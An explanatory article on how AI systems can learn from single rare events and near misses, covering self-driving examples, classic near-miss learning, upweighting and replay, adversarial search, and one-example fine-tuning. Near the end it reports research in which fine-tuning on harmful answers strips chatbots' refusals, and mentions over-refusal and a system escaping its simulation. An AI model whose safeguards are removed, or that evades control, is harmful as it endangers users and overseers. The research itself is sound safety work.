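# Training AI systems on single rare events and near misses

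## Rare events, near misses and what it means to learn from them

Machine-learning systems learn from large numbers of examples and tend to be reliable where examples are plentiful. But the failures that matter most for safety are rare, and some have happened only once or only nearly happened. Companies that run self-driving cars or chatbots face the practical question of whether one such episode can change a system's behaviour in the right way. Older research in artificial intelligence and accident prevention also addresses this question.

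Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour on a residential street when a child steps out from behind a parked van, 15 metres ahead. The car takes half a second to begin braking, then slows at 7 metres per second squared and stops after 14.4 metres, about 60 centimetres short of her. (The case is imaginary, but the figures are ordinary for a dry road.) If she had stepped out a quarter of a second later, the car would have hit her at about 20 kilometres an hour. The company's cars meet a scene like this once in five million miles, and afterwards the company has one recording, with perhaps twenty seconds of camera images, speed, steering and braking. The question is how training can use that single recording.

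### How a model learns

The software in such a car rests largely on neural networks. A neural network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training needs a loss, which measures how far the network's output on an example lies from the wanted output. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly, and the training program moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

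$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x_i)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, ℓ for the loss on example x_i, B for the number of examples the program processes together in a batch, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The program then repeats the step with the next batch, many thousands of times. Nothing in the formula distinguishes the child from an empty road. The recording of her adds one term to one sum, and later batches, nearly all of them ordinary driving, keep changing the parameters. Engineers keep η small because a large step that fits one example tends to worsen the fit to others.

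The source of the "wanted output" depends on the method. In imitation learning, it is whatever a demonstrator did. A driving network is given camera images recorded from a human driver's car and learns to reproduce that driver's steering and braking. Similarly, in the first and longest phase of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote. This is a problem in the van example, because if the recorded driver came down the street at 40 and braked at the last moment, the network learns to do the same.

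Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of a demonstrator. The system tries actions, often in simulation, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. With either method, training shapes the policy, the learned rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it observes. Near misses are awkward here too, but for a different reason. If the score counts only collisions, the van episode scores as highly as an uneventful trip because nothing collided. Designers can avoid this by also penalising small margins.

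Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a small, chosen set of examples, or even just one. It can use either method.

### Some definitions

A rare event is a situation so infrequent in ordinary data that it appears only a few times, or never, in a model's training data. *Experiencing the Improbable*, an article on how organisations learn, distinguishes two senses of the term: a low probability estimated from frequencies, which is the only sense the loss formula can represent, and a unique occasion for making sense of things.

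A near miss is an episode that could have caused harm but did not. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, adds that the harm would have needed only "slightly different circumstances". The quarter of a second in the van case meets that condition. An incident is a failure recorded in real use, with or without harm. Aviation defines incidents differently. The international definition, which appears in Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), excludes accidents and includes anything else that affected, or could have affected, the safety of a flight.

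A catastrophe is an outcome so bad that it must not happen even once. A training method that works only after a few catastrophes has therefore already failed, so it is worth a lot of effort to learn from near misses.

### Winston's arch

In artificial intelligence, "near miss" originally had a different meaning. Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), described a program that learned concepts from scenes of children's building blocks. Minsky and Papert's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972) goes through the program's best-known lesson, the arch, in four scenes.

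The program turns each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as "supports" and "touches". Scene 1 is an arch, made of two uprights with a brick across them, and the program stores its network under that name. In scene 2 the uprights touch, and the teacher says that this is not an arch. The program compares the two networks, finds "touches" only in the second, and marks that relation as forbidden. Scene 3 lacks the support relations, and the teacher rejects it too, so the program marks support as required. Scene 4 has a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the teacher accepts it. The program searches its memory for the smallest class that contains both bricks and wedges, finds "prism", and widens the description to allow any prism on top. It now describes an arch as a prism resting on two uprights that do not touch.

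Scenes 2 and 3 are near misses in this older sense: examples that just fail to belong to the class, ideally because of a single difference, so that there is no doubt about why they fail. In *Lecture 15*, a class given at MIT in 2010, Winston pointed out that near misses always narrow a concept while positive examples always widen it. He stressed the contrast with methods that need thousands of trials and learn very little from each.

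The result is lovely, but it depends heavily on more than the four scenes. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015) lists among the program's limitations that the teacher had to know how the program represented the concept internally and had to label the near misses. Minsky and Papert warned that examples in the wrong order could permanently mislead the program. It also needed built-in priorities that ranked support and contact above colour. Later work made this dependence explicit. Ellman's *Explanation-Based Learning* surveys programs that draw a justified general rule from one training example, and reliance on background knowledge is one of their defining traits. So one example can be enough when the learner already knows nearly everything relevant. This matters for present-day models because a large language model starts fine-tuning with a great deal of background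 knowledge, while a small network that starts from random parameters has none.

Minsky and Papert described two extreme views of learning. On the numerical view, each trial slightly strengthens or weakens something. On the symbolic view, each trial changes the structure of the learner's program, and the apparent slow improvement is an illusion. They preferred the symbolic view, while admitting that it was extreme. Modern systems learn numerically and have progressed very far that way, but it is still an open question whether many small parameter changes can have the same effect as one "must not touch".

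### Near misses in safety engineering

Engineers turned to near misses because they had fewer and fewer accidents to study. According to an LSE blog review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*, there were 51 fatal commercial aeroplane accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown; in 2016 scheduled airlines in the United States had their sixth consecutive year without a fatality. Flight Safety Foundation (2022) concludes that an industry that learns mainly from accidents learns less as it gets safer.

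Near misses are more common than accidents and do less harm. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes them as fragments of an accident that can be observed without the accident happening. Near misses preceded the Concorde crash, the Paddington rail crash in London and an explosion at a Morton Salt chemical plant, and some of the same events recurred in the disasters. The United States began systematically collecting reports of near misses in aviation after TWA Flight 514 crashed near Washington in 1974, killing all 92 people on board. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, another airline had already had a similar near miss but had warned only its own pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, takes voluntary, confidential reports and gives pilots who file them limited protection from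 penalties.

Having the reports is not enough to prevent accidents. Tamuz describes how the system's analysts noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they followed at the prescribed distance. The warning never reached the right officials at the aviation regulator, who acted only after several accidents.

Organisations also have to choose which near misses to study, because there are too many to investigate them all. According to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), an account of work led by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights, and very few of these flights end in an accident. The National Academy of Engineering committee explains that a high threshold for reporting can miss unanticipated dangers,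 while a low one produces more false alarms than analysts can handle. A robotaxi company faces the same trade-off when it decides how close a call must be for the recording to be kept. People also misjudge the near misses they do notice. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses, where chance helped to avert the failure, than from obvious failures. A reinforcement learning score that counts only collisions has the same fault, because it does not penalise near misses.

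### Making one event into more than one

The classic treatment of learning from a single event comes from organisation theory. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) says that an organisation can experience the event more richly or simulate experience it never had. Beck and Plowman (2009), in *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly*, explain that the first strategy involves attending to more aspects of the event as it unfolds, collecting more interpretations from more people, and letting those people disagree about which outcomes they would have preferred. The second strategy involves learning from events that nearly happened and histories that might have happened. For example, an airline can treat a near collision as a small sample of what a collision would be like. March and colleagues cautioned that neither strategy guarantees valid knowledge. A rich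 account of an event can still be wrong, and an imagined history contains any errors its author made.

The Flight Safety Foundation advises treating a unique event as a detailed story, not as a single data point. In the loss formula above, however, such an event is a single data point.

In the van example, the missing detail is a partner scene that differs from the recording in one respect and ends differently, which would turn the recording into a near miss in Winston's sense. In one possible partner scene, the child steps out a quarter of a second later and is hit, so the only difference is luck. In another, the car approaches at 30 kilometres an hour and stops after 9.1 metres, with almost 6 metres to spare. The difference here is speed, which the car controls. This suggests that the useful lesson concerns the seconds before the child was visible, when the car could have slowed for a gap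 it could not see into. The recording contains neither scene, so somebody has to choose a good one and supply it.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, make a similar point about failures in offices that use AI. Organisations often store an incident as a prohibition, "do not do that again". Li and Zhao argue that the variable that separated success from failure is what carries over to new cases, and that the system should check it before acting. They propose this without experimental evidence that a model trained on such variables does better.

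### Four responses

The simplest response is to upweight the event, which means making it count more in training by multiplying its loss or showing it more often.

A company can also generate synthetic variants of the episode, which keep what made it dangerous (a child hidden until the last second) and change the van, the weather or the child's height. These variants are the machine-learning counterpart of the hypothetical histories in March's paper. To generate them, the company has to decide what made the episode dangerous.

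In adversarial search, people or programs look for situations in which the model fails before any incident has happened. Training the model on the failures they find is called adversarial training.

The company can instead fine-tune the finished model directly on the incident. This is quick, but how well the model generalises depends entirely on what it learned in earlier training.

In practice these mix. Engineers may fine-tune on synthetic variants, or upweight what a search has turned up.

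### Three tests of a fix

*Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* treats a lesson from one example as an initial conjecture, which later examples confirm or refute. Any fix made after the van episode should be treated as a conjecture too, and there are three things to check.

Recurrence is the return of the same failure. To test for it, researchers put the retrained car back on the same street, with the same van and the same child, and see whether it keeps a safe margin. This is the easiest test to pass, and also the easiest to pass for a bad reason, because a car that has only memorised the street will do well.

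Transfer means that the fix also prevents related failures, such as when a cyclist comes out from behind a bus or a toddler from between two hedges at dusk. Deciding which failures count as related takes judgement. *Wisdom in the Wild* (2022) raises the question of how much detail organisations should record about each event in a series of one-off events. A useful record has to be more general than "white van, girl in a red coat" but more specific than "streets are dangerous", which is too broad to act on.

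Side effects are changes in the rest of the system's behaviour. A car that stops beside every parked vehicle passes the first two tests but is useless, and drivers behind it may run into it. The equivalent fault in a chatbot is over-refusal, where a model trained not to repeat one dangerous answer also refuses harmless questions that share some words with the original request. Measuring side effects takes a large sample of ordinary driving or conversation, because they can appear in any situation.

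In the van case, a good fix makes the car slow down when a van, a bus, a hedge or anything else hides a place from which a person could emerge, but not so much that it can't get down the street.

### What the evidence can show

Theory can establish how much one example changes a model under stated assumptions. The assumptions are its weakness, since a proof about a learner with no prior knowledge may have little bearing on one trained on much of the internet.

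Experiments on language models allow proper controls. A researcher can train two copies that differ only in whether they were trained on a particular example, then repeat the comparison with other examples. But the researcher also picks the failure, and often picks one that is tidier than most real incidents, with a clear right answer.

Engineers can rerun the van episode in a driving simulator ten thousand times at different speeds without endangering anyone. What they can learn depends on whether the simulation is closed-loop, meaning the world reacts to the car's actions, or plays back a fixed recording in which the child walks the same path whatever the car does. Even in a closed-loop simulation, the child's reactions come from a model, which may not match how a real child would react.

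Only the record of deployed robotaxis and chatbots covers failures in real use, but it is also the hardest evidence to interpret. Companies change many things at once, publish little about the training behind a correction, and have no second fleet without the fix for comparison. A period without near misses after a fix is also weaker evidence than it seems. If near misses like the one at the van happen independently, once every five million miles on average, the next million miles have about an 82 percent chance of passing without one, even if nobody has fixed anything.

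## Why a rare event leaves little trace in training, and what upweighting can do

The single recording of the child behind the van can change a network only a little, as a short calculation shows. The calculation also shows why giving that recording more weight, the obvious remedy, helps less than one would hope.

### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose each training example shows the event with probability p. The average gradient then splits into two parts:

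$$g = (1-p)\, g_{\text{ordinary}} + p\, g_{\text{event}}$$

When p is 1 in 100,000, the event's gradient counts toward the average gradient at a hundred-thousandth of its size. The event's gradient may be large, because a network usually handles an unfamiliar event badly. But even if it were a thousand times the size of the average gradient from ordinary examples, it would supply only about 1 percent of the total.

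The training program also has to estimate this average from a finite sample, and for rare events the estimate is poor. Count an example as 1 if it shows the event and 0 if it doesn't. That number has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the share of events among N independent examples has variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing by p² gives the variance relative to the thing being estimated:

$$\text{relative variance} = \frac{1-p}{Np}$$

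For p = 1 in 100,000 and N = 100,000, this is about 1, so the typical error is as large as the quantity itself. A sample of this size has a 37 percent chance of containing no events. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the quantity requires an N of about 10 million, enough for a hundred events. The van scene occurs once in five million miles, so the same accuracy would require 500 million miles of driving. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the square root of the same formula for the accuracy of plain random simulation, and concludes that the method takes too much computation for small probabilities.

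### The curse of rarity

The formula so far covers only the noise from having few events. Ordinary examples also add noise, as Liu and Feng showed in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). They divide driving data into normal and critical events, and assume that the gradients from normal events average out to zero. Under this assumption, training on uneventful miles does not, on average, help the network learn to avoid collisions, but the individual gradients still change its parameters.

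There are two ways to estimate the gradient from the same N examples. One averages the gradients of all the examples, and the other sets the gradients of the normal examples to zero before averaging. Both estimates are correct on average, but if a typical gradient is about as large for normal events as for critical ones, the variance of the first is at least 1/p times that of the second. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they define rarity as r = −log₁₀ p and write the factor as 10^r. The factor is inversely proportional to p, so for a probability of 1 in 100,000, r is 5 and the factor is 100,000.

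Even the estimate that ignores normal driving rests on only Np events, so its relative variance is at least (1 − p)/(Np). Including normal driving increases the relative variance by a factor of 1/p. Under these assumptions, reaching a typical relative error of 10% would take about a trillion examples with normal driving included, instead of 10 million without it.

Liu and Feng argue that the equal-size assumption roughly holds early in training, when the parameters are still close to random. It is less plausible for a network that already drives well, because familiar scenes then produce small gradients and unfamiliar ones produce large gradients. The trillion figure is therefore probably far too pessimistic for fine-tuning. The shortage of events remains in either case, and it gets worse as the car gets safer. Liu and Feng note that in safety-critical perception, common objects can outnumber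 rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual rebalancing methods work for ratios below about a thousand.

In an earlier draft with the same title, Liu and Feng (2022) explained why collecting crashes alone would not be enough. To reduce crashes, the gradient must reflect the difference between what leads to a crash and what avoids one, so the critical data must also include near misses. These near misses play the same role in the gradient as the partner scene that the van recording lacks.

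Liu and Feng propose three approaches, which engineers can combine. The first is to gather or generate more critical events and train on those alone, as their own dense reinforcement learning does for safety testing. The second is to build models that generalise and reason better, as people do when they learn to drive in under a hundred hours. Liu and Feng see promise in large language models and vision-language models, although these sometimes make things up. The third is to make critical situations rarer, for example with roadside sensors that detect what the van hides, or with formal rules that produce defensive driving, such as slowing down for a gap that the car's sensors cannot cover.

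### Giving the event more weight

Upweighting rests on an old statistical identity, importance sampling. Suppose the data come from a distribution P, but one wants the average of some quantity f under another distribution Q, in which the event is more common. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f(X)] = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{Q(X)}{P(X)}\, f(X)\right]$$

An example's weight is how many times more often it would appear under Q than in the training data. If the event makes up 1 in 100,000 examples and the engineers want it to make up 1 percent, its weight is 1,000. Multiplying its loss by 1,000 has the same effect on average as showing it 1,000 times as often, but one large step is riskier than many small ones because the gradient is reliable only near the current parameters.

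Upweighting fixes the first problem in this section, the event's tiny share of the gradient, but not the second, its relative variance. Multiplying the event's contribution by 1,000 multiplies both its average and its typical error by 1,000, so the relative variance doesn't change. With one real example, a large weight also amplifies incidental details, such as the white van, the low sun and the red coat. It pushes the network to brake for white vans in low sun as strongly as to slow down for hidden gaps, and nothing in the recording shows which of these the network should learn.

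Statisticians measure the cost with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would carry about as much information:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares unequal weighting to an opinion poll in which a few people's votes count far more than the rest, and notes that the effective sample size drops towards 1 when one weight dominates. In a set of 100,000 examples, giving one example a weight of 1,000 cuts the effective sample size to about 9,300. A weight of 100,000, which gives that example half of the total weight, cuts it to 4.

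Importance sampling has worked much better where people can draw new samples from Q instead of reweighting old ones from P. *Safe Start* (2026) describes how, with well-designed sampling of this kind, the number of samples needed can grow only with the logarithm of 1/p. But this requires a simulator or some other source of new dangerous scenes, which a single recording cannot provide.

### Why the weight wears off

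A stranger problem is that upweighting can lose its effect as a large network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, half of each. They weighted the two classes by ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the whole set. Early in training, the weights had a clear effect on how many test images the networks classified as dogs. The effect then faded, and by the end the weights had no clear relation to the answers. On a typical test image, 82 percent of the differently weighted models gave the same label, after a vote over nine random starts for each weighting. Among models that differed only in their random start, 78 percent did.

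The reason lies in the usual loss for classification, cross-entropy. Let z be an example's margin, meaning how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. For large z the loss is close to e^(−z), and a weight w changes it to

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\ln w)}$$

So a weight of 1,000 acts as if the example lay 6.9 units closer to the boundary. A network with enough parameters can fit every training example. Once it has, further training keeps increasing all the margins without limit, so a fixed 6.9 units eventually becomes negligible. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out the theory behind the observation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

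*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple explanation of the result for a straight boundary. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. Long training ends at the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest points on each side, and the extra copies don't move that boundary because they are in the same place as the original.

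The network fits the rare example whatever its weight, so it passes the test for recurrence described earlier. The weight was supposed to move the boundary around the example so that the network would get similar cases right too, but after long training the weight no longer has that effect.

How much this matters depends on how long training lasts. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its answers took more than 100 epochs to settle. People normally fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so the weights still affect its answers at the end of a normal run.

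Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the early benefit with a small, exactly solvable model. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, ordinary training takes about √R times as long to learn the distinctions among the rare classes as among the common ones. Suitable weights make the model learn all the distinctions at about the same speed, without changing the end point. In their experiment with handwritten digits, two classes had 100 examples each and two had 10. The unweighted network separated the common classes by step 40, but didn't separate the rare ones from each other until step 183. With weights, it was progressing evenly on all four by step 70. If the square-root relationship held at a ratio of 100,000, the rare distinctions would take about 316 times as long to learn, and most training runs would have ended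 by then.

Stopping early is therefore one way to keep the effect of a weight. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, is another, because it stops the margins from growing forever. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training and puts no penalty on large parameters, did not. They considered this an unsatisfactory remedy because the influence of a weight of 1,000, for example, then depends on the size of an unrelated penalty or on when training stops, and they knew of no principled way to choose either.

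Wang and colleagues changed the loss instead. If the loss falls like 1/z rather than e^(−z) as the margin z grows, a weight w in effect divides the margin by w. Because this change is proportional, it persists however large the margins become. In their theory, when one class is τ times as common as the other, the best weight for the rare examples is about τ³, or 1,000 for a ratio of ten to one. On photographs of cats and dogs at that ratio, and on portraits in which the rarest group had 33 examples, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points of test accuracy. The theory also allows for a rare class with a single example, provided that what the example shares with the rest of its class stands out clearly enough from its random details. Nobody knows whether a given incident meets that condition after seeing it only once.

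### Replaying rare experience

Reinforcement learning has its own form of upweighting. Many systems store their experience in a memory, the replay buffer, and train on samples from it. Sampling every memory equally often wastes most of the effort on routine moments. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replay surprising moments more often. Their measure of surprise is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the future score the network predicted for an action and the estimate after one more step. If uᵢ is the size of this error for memory i, plus a small constant, the chance of replaying it is

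$$P(i) = \frac{u_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k u_k^{\alpha}}$$

where α sets how strongly surprise counts, and α = 0 gives every memory the same chance.

"Prioritized Experience Replay" tests prioritised replay on a toy problem called the Blind Cliffwalk. The program has to choose the right one of two actions n times in a row, and any mistake ends the attempt. Random play succeeds on average once in 2ⁿ attempts, which for n = 16 is once in 65,536. The replay memory held exactly one rewarded step among the failures, and prioritised replay needed far fewer updates than uniform replay to learn the task. Adding prioritised replay to a standard learning program also improved its results on 41 of 49 Atari games.

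Schaul and colleagues warned that always replaying the most surprising memory makes training sensitive to random noise in the scores and narrows it to a few examples, which the network then overfits. To limit these problems, they kept some randomness in the choice. They corrected for the uneven sampling with importance weights, which reach full strength at the end of training, so the method mostly changes how fast the network learns. Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, later found that with neural networks none of the prioritised variants consistently beat uniform replay in control tasks.

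Surprise may also be unreliable for picking out near misses. If the score counts only collisions, the van episode may produce little surprise, and the program will then seldom replay it.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) describe a different danger in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A policy that has learned to avoid catastrophes stops generating examples of them, and the old examples drop out of the replay buffer or become a vanishing fraction of it. The network then forgets, and the policy can drift back to the same mistake. Their hypothetical example is a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians now and then to remember that it shouldn't. A very large penalty doesn't help once the examples that carry it are gone.

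Their remedy is a separate memory that never discards dangerous situations. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the program stores the last k steps before it as dangerous and the earlier steps as safe. It trains a second network, the fear model, on equal numbers of each, and subtracts the predicted danger from the score. In toy problems, this program learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely, while the standard one kept returning to it. The method seemed not to help when k was too small, because the fear model gave a warning only once the crash was inevitable. In the van case, k would have to be large enough to include steps before the child was visible. The fear model also needs catastrophes to learn from, and in real driving it would have to use near misses or simulated catastrophes instead.

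The same arithmetic turns up in the training of current language models. A common method has the model write a group of N answers to one problem and then makes the correct ones more likely. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from it. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group produces an update but misses a rare kind of correct answer. If μ is the chance that an answer is correct and t the chance that it is correct in the rare way, the probability is

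$$(1-t)^N - (\mu-t)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

Suppose 50 percent of a model's sampled answers are correct, and 1 percent of all its answers are a rare correct one. The chance that a group of samples produces an update but misses the rare answer is then 49 percent for groups of two, 92 percent for groups of eight and less than 1 percent for groups of 512. Groups of about eight are as large as is practical. An update that misses the rare answer can also make it less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the common answers have gained.

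Plyusov and colleagues reduce the weight of problems that the model already solves most of the time. With groups of eight sampled answers per problem, this raised the share of mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1 to 70.3 percent. That is a good gain for a one-line change, but the method cannot reinforce an answer that never appears. Replay could in principle keep a rare answer available for training once it has appeared. *ExGRPO* (2025) describes a method that replays a language model's successes.

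### What a network can learn from a single example

Feldman (2019), however, argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that fitting a single odd example is often necessary. He models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, a few common and most of them rare. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species from many angles. In a sample of n examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. If such an example comes from a subpopulation with a frequency of around 1/n, the learner will see similar examples again, and memorising the label will help it classify them. If the example comes from a far rarer subpopulation, memorising it is useless but does little harm. The learner can't tell from one example which case it is, so it has to memorise both kinds to achieve the lowest average error.

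Under Feldman's definition, a network has memorised an example's label if it is likely to get the label right when trained with the example, but not when trained on the same data without it. He also calculates how much error increases without memorisation, using 50,000 samples from 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law. The second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the samples are the only one from their subpopulation, and a learner that fits none of these has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible.

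Feldman's argument concerns average error, in which every mistake counts the same. It therefore understates how much rare cases matter for safety, since a subpopulation too rare to affect the average may be the one in which someone dies. The argument also depends on what he calls coupling, meaning that fitting one member of a subpopulation changes the network's answers on the others. He proves this for some simple learners and thinks it likely for deep networks. Whether the van recording is useful elsewhere depends on coupling too. Memorising it will help at the next hedge if the network's internal description groups the scene with other hidden gaps, but not if it groups the scene with other white vans.

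L2 regularisation keeps upweighting effective by stopping the network from fitting every example easily. But according to Feldman, limiting memorisation reduces accuracy most on rare cases. An engineer who regularises the network and gives one incident a large weight could therefore preserve what it learns from that incident but make it worse on the other examples that appear only once, some of which may be warnings that nobody has recognised yet.

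Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) prove in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that a linear model can recover features seen exactly once in training well enough to handle new combinations of them. Their proof relies partly on most examples containing at most one rare feature, which leaves little doubt about what caused the unusual result. Winston's near misses relied on the same condition.

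They then trained image networks to add up three handwritten digits, and included some characters from another collection, each of which appeared only once. Networks that processed each image separately and then combined the results could add up two of these one-off characters that they had never seen together. Networks that took in all three images at once did much worse, as did networks with regularisation strong enough to prevent memorisation. So a self-driving car trained on one example of a hidden child and one of black ice might cope with both together, but only if its network represents them separately, and an ordinary street scene is not already divided into separate images as the digits were.

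### Searching instead of waiting

The approaches so far accept that the event is rare and try to compensate. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a model of learning with catastrophes in which frequency hardly matters. The model counts a single real catastrophe as total failure. It also adds an oracle, a judge that can look at any record of what a system observed and did, real or imagined, and decide whether it was catastrophic. The oracle should label a record catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that one could expect it to cope. The oracle is too slow to advise the system in real use, but engineers can consult it beforehand as often as they like.

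With unlimited questions, making a system safe is simple:

1. Run the system in every possible environment and show the oracle each record.
2. If one of them is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a score of −1, retrain and go back to step 1.
3. If none is, let the system act in the real world.

The loop ends if the system can learn at all, because the system needs only a limited number of failures before it acts safely, and each failure the loop finds counts towards that number. The argument does not depend on how common the failures are.

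Step 1 is impractical because there are too many scenes to check. If 50 yes-or-no details describe a street scene, there are about 10¹⁵ scenes, and a simulator that ran a million of them a second would need 36 years for one round. Each additional detail doubles the time. Christiano's practical substitute is an adversary, a second system rewarded for finding catastrophic scenes, which makes the loop a form of adversarial training. He did not expect this to work on its own. He also doubted that a human could serve as the oracle for a very capable system, because its catastrophic actions might look harmless.

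The model also assumes that some policy is safe whatever happens. This assumption fails if the oracle judges only outcomes, because a child can always step out too close for any car to stop. The oracle has to judge the decision instead, which in the van case means knowing what speed is too fast for passing a parked van.

*Online Learning 2*, a blog post that sets out an idea of Jessica Taylor's, replaces the exhaustive search with an informed guess. It uses a bandit problem, in which a learner tries out several options with unknown payoffs and has to pick a good one. Here the options are K candidate policies. During an exploration phase catastrophes are harmless because they happen in simulation, and afterwards the learner commits itself to one policy. Its payoff is the reward minus the risk of catastrophe divided by τ, a tolerance that may be as small as one in a million. A standard method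 then needs a number of trials proportional to

$$\frac{K\,(b + 1/\tau)^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where b is the largest possible reward, ε the acceptable shortfall from the best policy and δ the acceptable chance of missing that target. The term 1/τ ruins it. A payoff that is nearly always around 1 but occasionally around minus a million takes an enormous number of trials to average.

Suppose the learner has a guess about where the catastrophes lie. Each policy has a true risk distribution, which gives the probability that each scene is the one involved, given that a catastrophe happens. The guess contains a grain of truth if it gives every scene at least 1/a of its true probability, for some known number a. The learner draws dangerous scenes from the guess and corrects for their frequency with importance weights, as in the formula for upweighting. It also caps the penalty at a(b +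 ε), which is safe because a policy that reaches the cap is already ruled out. The number of trials then depends on a(b + ε) instead of 1/τ. With b = 1, ε = 0.1, a tolerance of one in a million and a = 100, the squared term falls from about 10¹² to about 12,000. Any policy close enough to the best under the capped payoff is also close to the best under the original one.

This method requires conditions that the post calls "very tricky to meet". The learner must know how often each scene occurs in real use, and at least one candidate policy must carry no risk. The simulated catastrophes must also be harmless, and the post expresses doubt that they would be for a system able to escape its simulation. Most importantly, the guess must hold for every policy and every scene. If it gives zero probability to children behind vans, no value of *a* will work.

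Still, the result suggests using a single incident to decide where to look, rather than giving it a large weight in the loss. The van recording is poor evidence about how to drive, but it shows that the guess should include hidden pedestrians. That guess can be off by a factor of a hundred and still save nearly all of the work.

### What a clean test shows

However the engineers obtain their fix, they will test it, and they hope to see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still give a clean result 5 percent of the time satisfies

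$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 95 percent confidence, no failures in 330 trials still allows a failure rate of up to 0.9 percent, or one in 110. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 trials takes 300,000 trials without one. On the road, we would need 15 million miles without a near miss like the one at the van to show that they now happen less than once in five million miles.

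Testing only on dangerous scenes gives a much tighter limit on failures per mile from the same number of trials. Suppose all 330 trials use scenes with a hidden child, and the car meets such a scene once in five million miles. A failure rate of at most 0.9 percent per scene then means at most one such failure in 550 million miles.

That figure holds only if the 330 scenes are independent draws from the scenes the car will meet. If they are all variations on one recording, they share its street and its van, and may provide little more evidence about hidden pedestrians in general than a single trial would. The bound also fails if the engineers keep retraining the car until it passes the same 330 scenes, because by then those scenes are part of its training.

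## Experiments that train a language model on one example

Since 2025, several groups have trained a large language model on a single example. Some of the results are surprising, but in most of these experiments the model had already learned, in some form, what the example showed.

### Repairing a model with one refusal

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo this training, even when a customer requests it only to get better summaries. In *Safety at One Shot* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, He and colleagues tried to repair such models with as little data as possible.

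The researchers first damaged each model by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. Then they trained it for ten epochs, or about ten steps, on one exchange in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the model declines and recommends following security guidelines. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, on 330 requests that were not in the training data.

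| Model | Before damage | After damage | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The numbers in the models' names give their size in billions of parameters. As the previous section showed, zero in 330 trials doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, but the drop is still very large. The repair worked about as well on models damaged with 1,000 harmful examples, lowering Llama's rate from 99.4 percent to 0 and Mistral's from 100 percent to 17.0 percent. It also lowered Llama's rate from 95.8 percent to 0 when the harmful training data included the same question about security checks with a harmful answer.

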